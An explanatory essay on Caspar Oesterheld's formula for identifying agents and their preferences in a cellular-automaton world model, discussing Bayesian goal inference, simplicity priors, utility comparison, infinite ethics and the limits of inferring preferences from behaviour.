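# Locating agents and their preferences in a physical world model: Oesterheld's formalization of preference utilitarianism

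## The problem: physics does not say who the agents are

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies preferences, summed over everyone who has them. It differs from Jeremy Bentham's older utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering, when people want something other than their own comfort. Brian Tomasik's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2006, revised 2017) gives the example of a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. The monk is hungry but is getting what he wants, which is what matters on the preference view. The view became common in the second half of the twentieth century. Its best-known defenders were the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, though Singer has since adopted a version of utilitarianism that counts only conscious experience.

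Applying preference utilitarianism requires knowing who has preferences and what those preferences are. This is fairly easy at a dinner table, where one can ask, but a physical description of the same dinner lists only states of matter. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), Caspar Oesterheld, then a student at the University of Bremen, proposed a formula for identifying agents and their preferences from such a description.

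Oesterheld illustrates the problem with a picture from the Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a toy universe of cells, each in one of a few states, which a fixed rule updates step by step. In the Game of Life, the cells form a square grid, and each is either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. A horizontal row of three on-cells shows how the rule works. Each end cell has only one neighbour on, so it goes off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle cell have three each, so they come on. The row is now vertical. A step later it is horizontal again, and it keeps alternating unless other on-cells disturb it.

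Hobbyists call one small repeating pattern in Conway's Game of Life a blinker. Oesterheld's picture shows a breeder, a much larger pattern that moves across the grid and leaves behind patterns that emit streams of further patterns. To satisfy everyone's preferences in this universe, we would need to know who is in it and what they want. The blinker might want to go on blinking, and the breeder might be one individual, many, or none. The complete description of this universe consists of the rule and a list of which cells are on, with no labels for agents or even for blinkers.

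### The sum and the list

Economists had a formula for preference utilitarianism long before Oesterheld's formalization, and it starts from utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the world, with higher numbers for histories the agent prefers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions, then some utility function represents them, meaning that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

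The formula itself, which Oesterheld takes from a 1982 chapter by the economist John Harsanyi, adds up one utility per agent:

W = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

Suppose a town can turn a plot of land into a park or a car park. Ann assigns a utility of 3 to the park and 0 to the car park, Ben assigns 0 and 3, and Cora assigns 1 and 0. The park wins by 4 to 3. But the unit of utility is arbitrary, so doubling Ben's numbers describes his preferences equally well, and then the car park wins by 6 to 4. This is the old problem of comparing utilities between people. Oesterheld says that writing utilities down makes the problem explicit but does not solve it. He sets it aside, hoping that using one procedure to find everybody's utility function will be fair enough.

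Oesterheld is interested in the formula's other input, the list of agents from 1 to n. In the town example, these agents are the residents. Harsanyi's sum takes both the list and each agent's utility function as given.

Oesterheld objects that this amounts to "consciousness-matter dualism". He means that the standard game-theoretic model separates the agent from its environment, not that it assumes souls. The agent acts on the environment and receives observations from it, but nothing in the environment can interfere with how the agent thinks, because the thinking happens elsewhere. The agent's utility function is given from the start and does not depend on its physical make-up. This model fits an actual game such as chess, where the player is not on the board, the pieces cannot capture her, and she cannot change the aim of the game partway through.

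Real agents are part of the physical world. A brain runs on the same physics as the table in front of it. A person's preferences come from physical processes in her body, and a fever or a few drinks will change what she wants as well as what she does. Oesterheld calls the older formulas incomplete, which seems fairer than calling them wrong. A town council with an electoral roll can use Harsanyi's sum as it stands. But the sum can't settle whether insects or companies should be counted, because it takes the list of agents as an input.

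Take the list away and two questions remain. Which objects are ethically relevant? And what is a given object's utility function?

Philosophers have mostly tried to answer the first question, which objects count, by naming a qualifying property, such as life, the ability to suffer, personhood, self-consciousness or the capacity for moral judgment. Oesterheld doubts that anyone can define these for physical systems in general, at least as the yes-or-no properties that the task requires. His doubt is easy to share on the grid, where whether a breeder is alive looks like a question about how far to stretch the word "alive". He therefore starts with the second question, what an object's preferences are, and hopes that answering it will also answer the first. If we could infer a utility function from any object, a meaningless patch of cells should get one that assigns every history the same number.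 The patch would then be indifferent between all outcomes, so it would not affect any choice between them and would not need to be excluded.

### Why put ethics into symbols

Oesterheld wanted a formal statement of preference utilitarianism partly because he thought it would help people who interpret the same moral sentence differently and then argue past one another. He also observed that science and engineering solve well-specified problems, so they cannot work on "make the world better" until somebody specifies it. The need is especially clear with intelligent machines, because nobody can program one to behave benevolently without specifying what that consists in, whereas a person told to be good fills in the gaps from habit and upbringing. He did not mean the formula as a guide for everyday decisions.

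Machine ethics seems to have been Oesterheld's main concern at first. In September 2014 he posted *Request for feedback on a paper about (machine) ethics* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post drew few public replies, though several people volunteered in private. In the abstract he included there, he singled out preference utilitarianism, from the standpoint of machine ethics, as the most promising approach to formal ethics. He also held that the formula could serve as a basis for discussing practical moral questions, even though no computer could evaluate it. He dropped the first claim from the published abstract and weakened the second, describing the formalization as "not immediately applicable" and as a first step. The philosophy journal *Synthese* received the paper on 23 April 2015, accepted it on 27 August and published it online on 16 September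 and in print in 2016.

In the 2014 request, Oesterheld also wrote, "I am not a moral realist." Moral realism is the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. He was offering a precise statement of one ethical ideal, without claiming it was the correct one. He added that since his formula is incomputable, one could argue that it is infinitely complex, and so does not challenge the conviction, common on LessWrong, that human values cannot be reduced to anything simple. That argument is a little hasty, because the central formula fits on one line, and being incomputable does not make it any longer to write down.

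### Why a toy universe

Oesterheld mentions string theory but chooses a cellular automaton because it is much easier to handle formally. A few people have proposed that our universe is itself a cellular automaton, among them the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse in the 1960s and later Stephen Wolfram, but he does not need them to be right. Even if physics turns out quite different, the toy model makes both questions explicit. It also removes moral intuitions that people have developed for their own circumstances, since nothing in a grid of cells looks like a person. However, somebody would have to translate any result into the actual laws of nature before it applied to anyone.

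His version, which he calls a cellular system, is looser than the Game of Life. It has three parts:

- C, a countable set of cells, which need not lie on a grid;
- S, a finite set of states that a cell can be in;
- d, a function that takes the state of the whole world and returns the next one, and which need not work by looking at a cell's neighbours.

For the blinker, C is the set of grid squares, S is the set of states (on and off), and d is the Game of Life's update rule. Oesterheld made the system deterministic for simplicity, but he expected little trouble extending the idea to worlds that involve chance.

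A history is the full sequence of world states from the first time step onwards, and a utility function assigns a number to each history. For example, one utility function gives 1 to every history in which a certain blinker never stops and 0 to all the rest. A structure is a finite set of cells together with their states at one time step, and it represents a physical object. The blinker's three on-cells are a structure. So are any two of them, and so is the middle one together with a blank cell a thousand squares away. The three-by-three block around the blinker contains 511 structures, one for each way of choosing at least one of its nine cells. Oesterheld's definition includes all of them, and restricting it to things that look like objects would mean answering the first question by hand.

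### Preferences in rocks, planets and thermostats

Participants in an earlier LessWrong discussion, which Oesterheld's paper does not cite, had already seen the need for a method this general through an argument about planets. In *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts*, Anna Salamon asked why one would design an agent that uses concepts like "could" and "should" when a look-up table or some jumble of wires might do. Vladimir Nesov saw no salient distinction, since an agent is one kind of jumble of wires. Another commenter proposed defining an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. A planet is not an agent under this definition because it does no such computing.

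The sceptic replied that people are only meat. If we can use a theory to find preferences in humans, the sceptic argued, we should also be able to use it to find them in a tree or a rock, even if the results are ridiculous. Anyone who separates humans from trees and rocks should rigorously explain why the line falls where it does. The commenter who had offered the definition read this as a call for a general theory of "how to extract preferences from any given object", and was unsure whether it was right. He thought his own informal definition was good enough for the question at hand. The sceptic answered that sorting things into agents and non-agents informally means using one's own brain as the measuring instrument without knowing how it works.

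That is a good statement of what Oesterheld was after, but the same exchange also contains a warning for him. The sceptic suspected that any interpretation of an object needs a starting point. Different starting points would give a rock different preferences, with no way to choose between them, while the structure of a human being might lead most starting points to the same result. Elsewhere in the thread, Silas Barta argued that a planet could also pass for an agent, one that prefers to move as the laws of motion dictate. Someone replied that the planet might just as well want to be a whale and be unable to manage it, since its orbit would look no different. The example illustrates a real difficulty, which is that when an object can do little, its behaviour is consistent with a great many goals.

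Tomasik influenced the paper. Oesterheld cites three of his essays and thanks him for comments that led Oesterheld to systematize the formalization. In Tomasik's essay, nothing matters in a universe of stars and desolate planets, but domino towers begin to matter once we add a creature whose one aim is to build them. It is therefore important to know when we have added a creature. Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room at that temperature, and whether opening a window thwarts that preference. He is first inclined to say that talk of preferences applies to agents, especially conscious ones. But people and animals are in a sense very complicated thermostats, and unless we stipulate a minimum level of complexity, he finds it natural to give the thermostat's preference an extremely tiny weight. He would rather see ten million thermostats thwarted than one mouse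 shivering for thirty seconds. He worries that microscopic processes that behave like thermostats might outweigh everything else by sheer number, and tentatively answers that larger systems may deserve more weight because they are more complex. Companies and nation states also pursue goals. When he wrote the essay, he did not care about them apart from the people in them, though he was not sure he would still hold this view on reflection.

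Tomasik writes that how far to extend the notion of a preference is "up to our hearts to decide". Oesterheld keeps this broad view of preferences but wants a formula to settle the question. He reasons that if goal-directed behaviour exists nearly everywhere, then preferences that count morally may too, in varying degrees, and there is no need to find a separate property that determines which objects have them.

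Oesterheld's formula draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, can predict its moves without knowing anything about its circuits, by supposing that it knows the rules and wants to win and then working out what a sensible opponent would do. The stance also works on very simple systems, such as thermostats, which is why it suits a universe made of cells. Dennett uses an assumed goal to predict behaviour, whereas Oesterheld starts with the structure and asks which goal would best account for it, still assuming that the agent is at least roughly rational. He treats each utility function as a hypothesis and the structure as data, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each utility function given the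 structure.

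## How the formula infers goals and adds them up

The formula works on the cellular system (C, S, d). A space is any finite set of cells, and a structure assigns a state to each cell in a space. A space of nine cells with two possible states each has 2⁹ = 512 possible structures, but it holds only one at a time. A history h is an infinite sequence of world states h(0), h(1), h(2), and so on. Since d is deterministic, h(0) determines all later states, so two histories of the same system can be compared by their starting states.

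Because a utility function u is defined over whole histories, a structure can have preferences about what happens long after it no longer exists, just as a person may want her grandchildren to prosper after her death.

### From a structure to its goals

Oesterheld starts by asking how we would find out what some very odd organism wants. We might put it into different surroundings and see which quantities it increases. But entropy (roughly, disorder) increases almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so we would not conclude that the organism wants more entropy. We would also be slow to credit it with a very complicated or specific goal. Bayes' theorem allows for both points:

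P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

Here str@i is the event that structure str exists at time step i. The left-hand side is the posterior probability that u is the structure's goal, given the structure. Oesterheld interprets it as the degree to which u matters to the structure.

A purely physical world contains the structure but no hidden "true intention" behind it, so it is not obvious what this probability refers to. Oesterheld treats "the goal of str is u" as equivalent to "an entity that wanted to maximize u chose str". This entity need not exist. Positing it provides an account of how the data arose, which statistical inference needs.

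The data are the arrangement of the structure's cells at one moment. Despite the thought experiment with the organism, the formula uses no record of behaviour. Similarly, someone who finds a corkscrew can work out its purpose from its shape without seeing anyone open a bottle. In *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), Oesterheld restated the formula and described this step as testing how suitable an agent is for maximizing u.

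**The likelihood, P(str@i | u),** is the chance that a roughly rational chooser who wants u would pick this structure for this space at this time step. These chances add up to 1 over all the structures that could fill the space. If all 512 arrangements of nine cells increase entropy equally well, a chooser who wants to increase entropy has no reason to prefer any of them, so each gets a likelihood of 1/512. Each would get the same likelihood from a chooser who wants nothing, so the structure provides no evidence for the entropy goal over indifference. A goal that only one arrangement serves could give that arrangement a likelihood close to 1. Oesterheld leaves the exact likelihoods open, partly because decision theorists disagree about what a rational chooser does.

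**The prior, P(u),** is the plausibility of the goal before considering the structure. Oesterheld does not want it to rule out evil or banal goals, since a utility function is only a hypothesis that explains a structure. He suggests Ray Solomonoff's simplicity prior, which gives more probability to hypotheses that a shorter program can describe. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with strings of digits. A two-line Python program can print zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes a longer program with a counter. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and a string that several programs can produce gets the sum of their weights.

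The prior is needed because some goals fit a structure too well. One such goal is that these nine cells be in exactly their present states at step i. A chooser with that goal would almost certainly pick this structure, so the likelihood rises from 1/512 to nearly 1. But a program needs about nine bits to list nine arbitrary cell states, which divides the prior by about 512 and cancels the gain. It needs more bits to specify the cells and the time step. A regular pattern takes fewer bits to describe, so the prior then cancels only part of the gain.

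Neth also describes a well-known weakness of this prior: program length depends on the programming language. In a language with suitably odd basic operations, ten zeros followed by ones would be the simpler string. The choice of language therefore affects the goals that Oesterheld's formula assigns, and he accepts that the priors are "ultimately subjective". Defenders of simplicity priors reply that their predictions converge as more data come in, but this doesn't help Oesterheld much because the only data about each structure are a single finite arrangement.

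**The divisor, P(str@i),** is the overall probability of the structure, found by multiplying likelihood by prior for each utility function and adding the results. Dividing by it makes a structure's posteriors sum to 1, which assumes that exactly one utility function is right. Oesterheld acknowledges that, intuitively, some structures have several goals and others have none. He mentions a version that would allow this, with a separate yes-or-no question for each utility function, but chooses the simpler one. Even a meaningless structure therefore gets posteriors that sum to 1, though he expects most of that probability to go to constant utility functions, which express indifference.

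The data should include the time step i because structures recur. For example, a blinker's horizontal row returns every second step. Without i, the row at step 0 and the row at step 2 would have the same goals. Those goals concern the whole history, so the first row could not have a goal for itself without having the same goal for every later copy in the same place. Oesterheld considered applying each structure's goals only to the part of the history from its own time step onwards. He rejected this because of Newcomb's paradox, in which a reliable predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, depending on its forecast of your choice. The past then seems to depend on what an agent does now, so the agent's goals should be able to cover the past too.

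### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Oesterheld's paper. Suppose two cells in a larger world sit beside two machines, also made of cells. Machine A starts only if both of our cells are on, and machine B starts if at least one is. Events elsewhere in the grid can jam either machine. We consider three hypotheses about what the pair of cells wants: nothing (indifference), machine A to run (goal A), or machine B to run (goal B).

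The possible structures are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where 1 means on and 0 means off. An indifferent chooser picks each with probability 0.25. A chooser who wants A picks 11 with probability 0.85 and mistakenly picks each of the others with probability 0.05. A chooser who wants B finds 01, 10 and 11 equally good, and so picks each of them with probability 0.3 and 00 with probability 0.1. Indifference is the simplest hypothesis, so it gets a prior of 0.5, and each goal gets 0.25.

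Suppose we find 11. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for indifference, 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 for A and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.4125, gives the first row of the table.

| Structure found | Indifference | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.303 | 0.515 | 0.182 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.588 | 0.059 | 0.353 |
| 00 | 0.769 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

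The structure 11 serves goal B as well as 01 does, yet finding 11 lowers the probability of B from 0.25 to 0.182, while finding 01 raises it to 0.353. This is because A explains 11 much better than B does. Indifference keeps a fair share of the probability in every row because two cells can't provide much evidence. With only four possible structures, a goal's probability relative to indifference can rise by at most a factor of four, whereas a structure of a thousand cells could in principle favour a goal overwhelmingly.

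### From goals to welfare

The posteriors serve as weights in the welfare of a structure:

U(str@i) = Σᵤ P(u | str@i) · u(h)

We multiply the utility that each utility function assigns to the actual history h by that function's posterior probability, then add up the results. Suppose goals A and B each have utility 1 when fulfilled and 0 otherwise, and indifference always has utility 0. If the cells hold 11, the pair's welfare is 0.515 when only machine A runs and 0.182 when only machine B runs.

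Oesterheld calls this weighted sum expected utility, but there is no true utility for it to estimate, so the sum is "as actual as possible". The expected value of a lottery ticket, by contrast, estimates a prize that somebody will or will not win.

Welfare depends on what really happens, whatever the structure believes. In the 2018 paper, Oesterheld turned this into a formula for happiness by replacing u(h) with the expected value of u given the information in the agent's own physical state. His example is Anna, whose main aim in life is to preserve the environment. Her welfare depends on the state of the environment under the preference formula, but on what her memories imply about the environment under the happiness formula. Bad news therefore lowers her happiness even if it is false.

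The weighted sum brings back the problem of comparing utilities between people. A rational chooser would pick the same structures under u as under 2u, so no structure can be evidence for one over the other. But doubling the utilities for goal A raises the pair's welfare in the first history from 0.515 to 1.03. Oesterheld leaves the general problem aside, but suggests in a footnote restricting utilities to a range such as 0 to 1. That would avoid infinite utilities and let us put everyone on the same scale.

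A bounded range is nearly necessary. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment that fits the evidence. He proved that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, its expected utilities do not converge, because some simple hypotheses involve payoffs that grow faster than their probabilities shrink. A similar problem arises in Oesterheld's formula, where the uncertainty is about goals rather than environments. In Python, multiplying a utility function by 10¹⁰⁰ takes eight extra characters, or 64 bits, so the simplicity prior divides the function's probability by about 10¹⁹ while its utility becomes 10¹⁰⁰ times as large. Larger multipliers with short descriptions widen this gap without limit. Restricting utilities to between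 0 and 1 avoids the problem and keeps every structure's welfare in the same range.

This still allows both u and ½u, since both fit within the range. To remove the duplicates, one has to stretch each function so that its best outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Economists call the resulting theory relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. In the town that must choose between a park and a car park, Ann and Cora would each give 1 to the park and Ben would give 1 to the car park, if those were the only possible outcomes. The park wins by 2 to 1, and doubling Ben's original numbers no longer changes the result, but Cora's mild preference now counts as much as Ann's strong one.

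The 0-to-1 scale may measure how much people care or may only treat them equally by decree. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, say that using it to compare people is a normative judgment, which treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argued that anyone who equates welfare with preference satisfaction must compare people this way. On that view, two people at the bottom of their rankings have none of their preferences satisfied, so neither is better off than the other. He took this as a reason to reject the view, because the scale gives odd results, such as counting someone who can imagine great bliss as worse off than someone in the same circumstances who can't.

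The scale also causes a problem specific to Oesterheld's formula. Karni and Weymark require each person's best and worst outcomes to differ, but an indifferent structure has no best or worst outcome. Oesterheld calls constant utility functions irrelevant to decisions, but this is true only when the histories being compared contain the same structures. Suppose that in one history our two cells hold 11 and only machine B runs, while in another they hold 00 and neither machine runs. If indifference has utility 0, the pair's welfare is 0.182 in the first history and 0 in the second. If indifference has utility 1, the figures are 0.485 and 0.769, so the order is reversed. Setting the constant to 0 by convention would remove the ambiguity, but a blank patch of cells would then contribute as much as an agent none of whose preferences were satisfied.

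The sum over u also poses a technical problem, because there are uncountably many utility functions (even the constant ones are as numerous as the real numbers). A sum over uncountably many terms can converge only if all but countably many of them are zero. The simplicity prior ensures this, because it gives probability zero to any function that no program can compute, and there are only countably many programs. The prior also excludes some natural goals, though Oesterheld does not mention this. One example is the goal with utility 1 if a certain blinker never stops and 0 otherwise. A program that reads the history step by step could never output the 1, because the blinker might stop at the next step. The prior does allow a close substitute, in which the utility approaches 1 the longer the blinker lasts.

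### Adding up the whole world

The last step is to add up the welfare of every structure that ever exists:

W(h) = Σᵢ Σₛₜᵣ Σᵤ P(u | str@i) · u(h)

The first sum runs over all time steps, the second over all finite sets of cells together with their states at that step, and the third over all utility functions. The formula therefore needs no list of agents. Our two cells contribute three terms at each step, one for each cell alone and one for the pair. A pattern that stays still for a thousand steps is counted a thousand times. Oesterheld relies on the posteriors to keep meaningless structures from affecting the result.

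Since histories never end, the total will often be infinite. Suppose our pair holds 11 forever, with the same posteriors at every step. It adds 0.515 per step in a history that fulfils only A and 0.182 per step in one that fulfils only B. Both sums grow without limit, so the two histories are equally good if we compare only their totals. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) shows that this is a serious problem for any theory that adds up value. In a universe with infinitely many happy and unhappy people, no human action changes the total, so preventing a catastrophe would be no better than causing one.

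Oesterheld instead compares the two series term by term, not by their sums. For each time step and each set of cells, we subtract the welfare in history h′ from the welfare in history h, and add up the differences. If the result is greater than zero, h is better. In the example, the difference for the pair is 0.333 in the first history's favour at every step. If the comparison gives no such result, Oesterheld says the histories are arguably incomparable, or we may call them roughly equal.

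The result can depend on the order in which we add the differences. In one of Bostrom's examples, an immortal's days are worth 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on in one world and 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on in another. Subtracting the second world's values from the first's gives −1, +2, −1, +2, …, and the running total is −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, …, which stays above zero from the fourth day on. This makes the first world better by the overtaking criterion, a standard rule in economics that *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) sets out. But both differences occur infinitely often, so we can also take three −1s before each +2. Every day still counts exactly once, but the running total now falls without limit. Oesterheld acknowledges the problem and cites Riemann's theorem that a series which converges only because its positive and negative terms offset each other can be rearranged to give any sum.

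Unlike days, finite sets of cells have no natural order, and an infinite grid has infinitely many of them at every time step. *Evaluating the Infinite* gives infinite streams of utility exact infinite values instead of only comparing them, so our pair would be worth 0.515ω in one history and 0.182ω in the other, where ω is a particular infinite number. But reordering infinitely many terms can change these values, and for utility spread over space the method needs a privileged point from which to start adding, which an endless uniform grid doesn't have.

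*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) studies a rule that ranks one world at least as high as another only if the differences in welfare add up to zero or more, or to positive infinity, in whatever order we add them. Under this rule, Bostrom's two worlds are incomparable. The paper's main theorem is that no ranking that satisfies three axioms compares more pairs of worlds than this one. Two of the axioms are hard to give up. One says that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and the other says that relabelling the people in both worlds in the same way doesn't change how the worlds compare. The third concerns mixing both worlds with another world. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many levels of welfare, a condition that Oesterheld's structures need not meet. Still, it suggests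 that the incomparability he allows for is more than a defect in his particular rule.

Oesterheld's setting has one advantage over Bostrom's. Every history contains the same sets of cells at the same time steps, so the terms always match up, and nobody has to decide which person in one world corresponds to which in the other. But his utility functions cover whole histories, so changing a single cell can alter the welfare of infinitely many structures, including ones that are far away or long gone, and may raise it for some while lowering it for others. Oesterheld writes that the series may still be usable "for comparing histories in many cases", but he does not work through any, and the claim looks optimistic for an infinite grid.

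### Why nobody can compute it

Oesterheld acknowledges that the total is incomputable. It sums over infinitely many time steps, structures and utility functions, and the simplicity prior is incomputable even for a single hypothesis. One can approximate that prior from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that produce the right output, but one never knows how much weight is still to come. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that conditional probabilities under this prior cannot even be approximated from below. Oesterheld's posteriors are also conditional probabilities, and their divisor is a sum over all utility functions.

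Computable approximations of the prior exist, but Neth showed that they do not always converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. Anyone who adopts one therefore loses the usual defence against the objection that the choice of prior is arbitrary. Applying the formula to the real world would also require complete information about every particle. Oesterheld points out that incomputability makes the formula hard to judge as well as to use, because nobody can run it on a test case and see whether the answer is sensible.

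## Does the formula recover what an agent wants?

The easiest test of the formula is a being that everyone agrees is an agent, such as an adult human. If the formula assigns her goals she does not have, we can hardly trust it with breeders and blinkers. Most of the difficulty comes from the likelihood, which is the chance that an approximately rational chooser who wants u would pick the structure. Oesterheld does not specify what rational choice is, how closely the chooser must approximate it or what the chooser knows, all of which affect the result.

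### Two theories of rational choice

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, while evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. The two nearly always agree, but they disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Suppose its forecasts are right 99% of the time. People who take only the closed box then get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theorists reply that the $1,000,000 is already in the box or not, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way.

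Suppose that, after the forecast, we find a small machine in front of the boxes, wired to take only the closed one, and we ask whether it wants money. Assume that the only possible structures are this machine and one that takes both boxes, and that the only hypotheses are "wants money" and "wants nothing", each with a prior of 0.5. A chooser who wants money picks the machine that is better by her decision theory with probability 0.9. If she is an evidential chooser, the posterior for "wants money" is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or 0.64. If she is a causal chooser, it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or 0.17, even though the cells are the same. If we had found the machine before the forecast, the causal chooser would have favoured it too, because its wiring would then have influenced the forecast.

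Reliable predictors are rare, but causal and evidential choosers also disagree about ordinary objects, because Oesterheld's utility functions cover the past. A causal chooser cannot change the past, so every structure serves a goal about the past equally well, and no structure is evidence of such a goal. An evidential chooser can prefer a structure because it is evidence that the past went as she wanted. Nearly every history that contains a certain wedding photograph also contains the wedding, so an evidential chooser who wants the wedding to have happened would pick the photograph over a blank sheet, and the formula would credit the photograph with wanting the wedding. We could prevent this by supposing that the chooser already knows the past, so that the photograph gives her no new evidence. But then she would also know what is in the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and would take both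 boxes even if she were an evidential chooser.

Oesterheld let goals cover the past because he thought the past can depend on what an agent does now. Causal decision theorists would reject that reason, so he seems to lean towards evidential decision theory, though he doesn't commit to either theory.

### When someone makes the same mistake every day

Every morning Maya leaves home at 8.40 for a nine o'clock meeting, walks for half an hour, and arrives ten minutes late. Most of us would say that she wants to be on time and underestimates the walk. But she would do the same if she wanted to be ten minutes late and judged the walk correctly.

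Her behaviour alone cannot settle this, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, and a planner, the procedure by which the agent turns what it wants into what it does. They suppose that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. Even then, the observer knows only that the planner, applied to the reward function, produces this policy. Any reward function at all can meet that condition, because some planner ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy,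 which in Maya's case would be:

- a planner that always produces Maya's behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything, so that she wants nothing and acts by rote;
- a greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for exactly what Maya does in each situation and 0 for anything else;
- the greedy pair with both signs reversed, so that Maya hates whatever she does and always does what she hates most.

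Maya's behaviour therefore gives little guidance to someone who wants to help her. The helper's regret is how much less their policy achieves, by Maya's true reward function, than the best possible policy would. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the helper does, some reward function compatible with Maya's behaviour makes the regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

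Preferring simple hypotheses, the usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity, may fail here. A short program can run the simplest pair that produces Maya's behaviour to get her policy, and a few more lines can turn that policy into any of the three pairs above. Those three pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. Reversing both signs of the correct pair also takes very little code, and gives a reward function exactly opposite to hers.

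The argument also works only if the sensible account of Maya is well above the minimum complexity, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They point out that a sensible account includes much detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgments about what is irrational vary between cultures, and even within one person.

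This conjecture matters because a sensible account, even a very long one, could still be the shortest way to generate Maya's behaviour if her brain really does combine something like wishes with something like planning. The rival pairs would then be slightly longer, and under a simplicity prior even twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable. Similarly, one can divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in silly ways, for example by writing the whole history into the laws, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide in physics. The case against simplicity is unproved but still serious, since the shortest program for Maya's behaviour may have no parts that we would recognize as wishes and planning.

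Oesterheld avoids much of this by assuming a planner instead of inferring one. He assumes that Maya is approximately rational, which rules out her acting by rote or choosing what she hates, so the formula should not mistake her wishes for their opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they cannot be derived from observation alone. The assumption does not fully rule out the greedy pair, since Maya could be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, but the prior gives little weight to a goal that has to list all her actions.

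A sensible goal with the bias written into it is a more serious rival. Suppose the chooser gives Maya any particular bad habit with probability 0.05, independently of the others. Each habit then lowers the probability of the hypothesis "wants to be on time" by a factor of 20, or about 4.3 bits. If Maya underestimates how long things take in a hundred kinds of situation, treating them all as mistakes lowers the probability by about 430 bits. Adding a preference for finishing everything late to her goal might lower it by 100 bits instead. The formula would then favor the hypothesis that she likes being late, and would rate a punctual life as worse for her. It would still treat a single odd habit as a mistake, because adding a preference for that habit would lower the probability by more than 4.3 bits. On these assumptions, the more consistent a bias is, the more likely the formula is to treat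 it as a preference.

We could loosen "approximately rational" to allow for typical human failings, but we would have to specify them, and a list that suits people may not suit an octopus or a pattern of cells. Recent research on inferring rewards still depends on such assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that one reward function underlies a person's choices and only the number of steps she looks ahead varies. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the agent learns to act well over time, rather than that it already does. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity is not enough without a correct account of how rewards lead to behaviour.

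Perfect rationality would not remove all ambiguity either. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that adding a bonus for entering a state and taking it back on leaving does not change which behaviour is best. Watching the agent in two environments with sufficiently different laws can determine its rewards up to a constant. Such bonuses hardly affect Oesterheld's formula, because they cancel out over a whole history, apart from a term for the starting state. Watching Maya in new environments would not explain her lateness, though, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

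Some biases distort what people perceive. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who chooses repeatedly among options like slot machines and misperceives some of the results. Suppose two machines pay out 20% and 60% of the time, and she mistakes half her losses for wins. She then behaves exactly like a clear-sighted user whose machines pay out 60% and 80% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that nobody who sees only the choices can tell the two users apart, however long they watch. Forcing a long run of losses on a machine can help, because a clear-sighted user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts results that contradict her expectations, keeps playing. But this test can fail when the distortion is fixed. For example, a user who overlooks some wins but never misreads a loss reacts to forced losses just as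 a clear-sighted user does.

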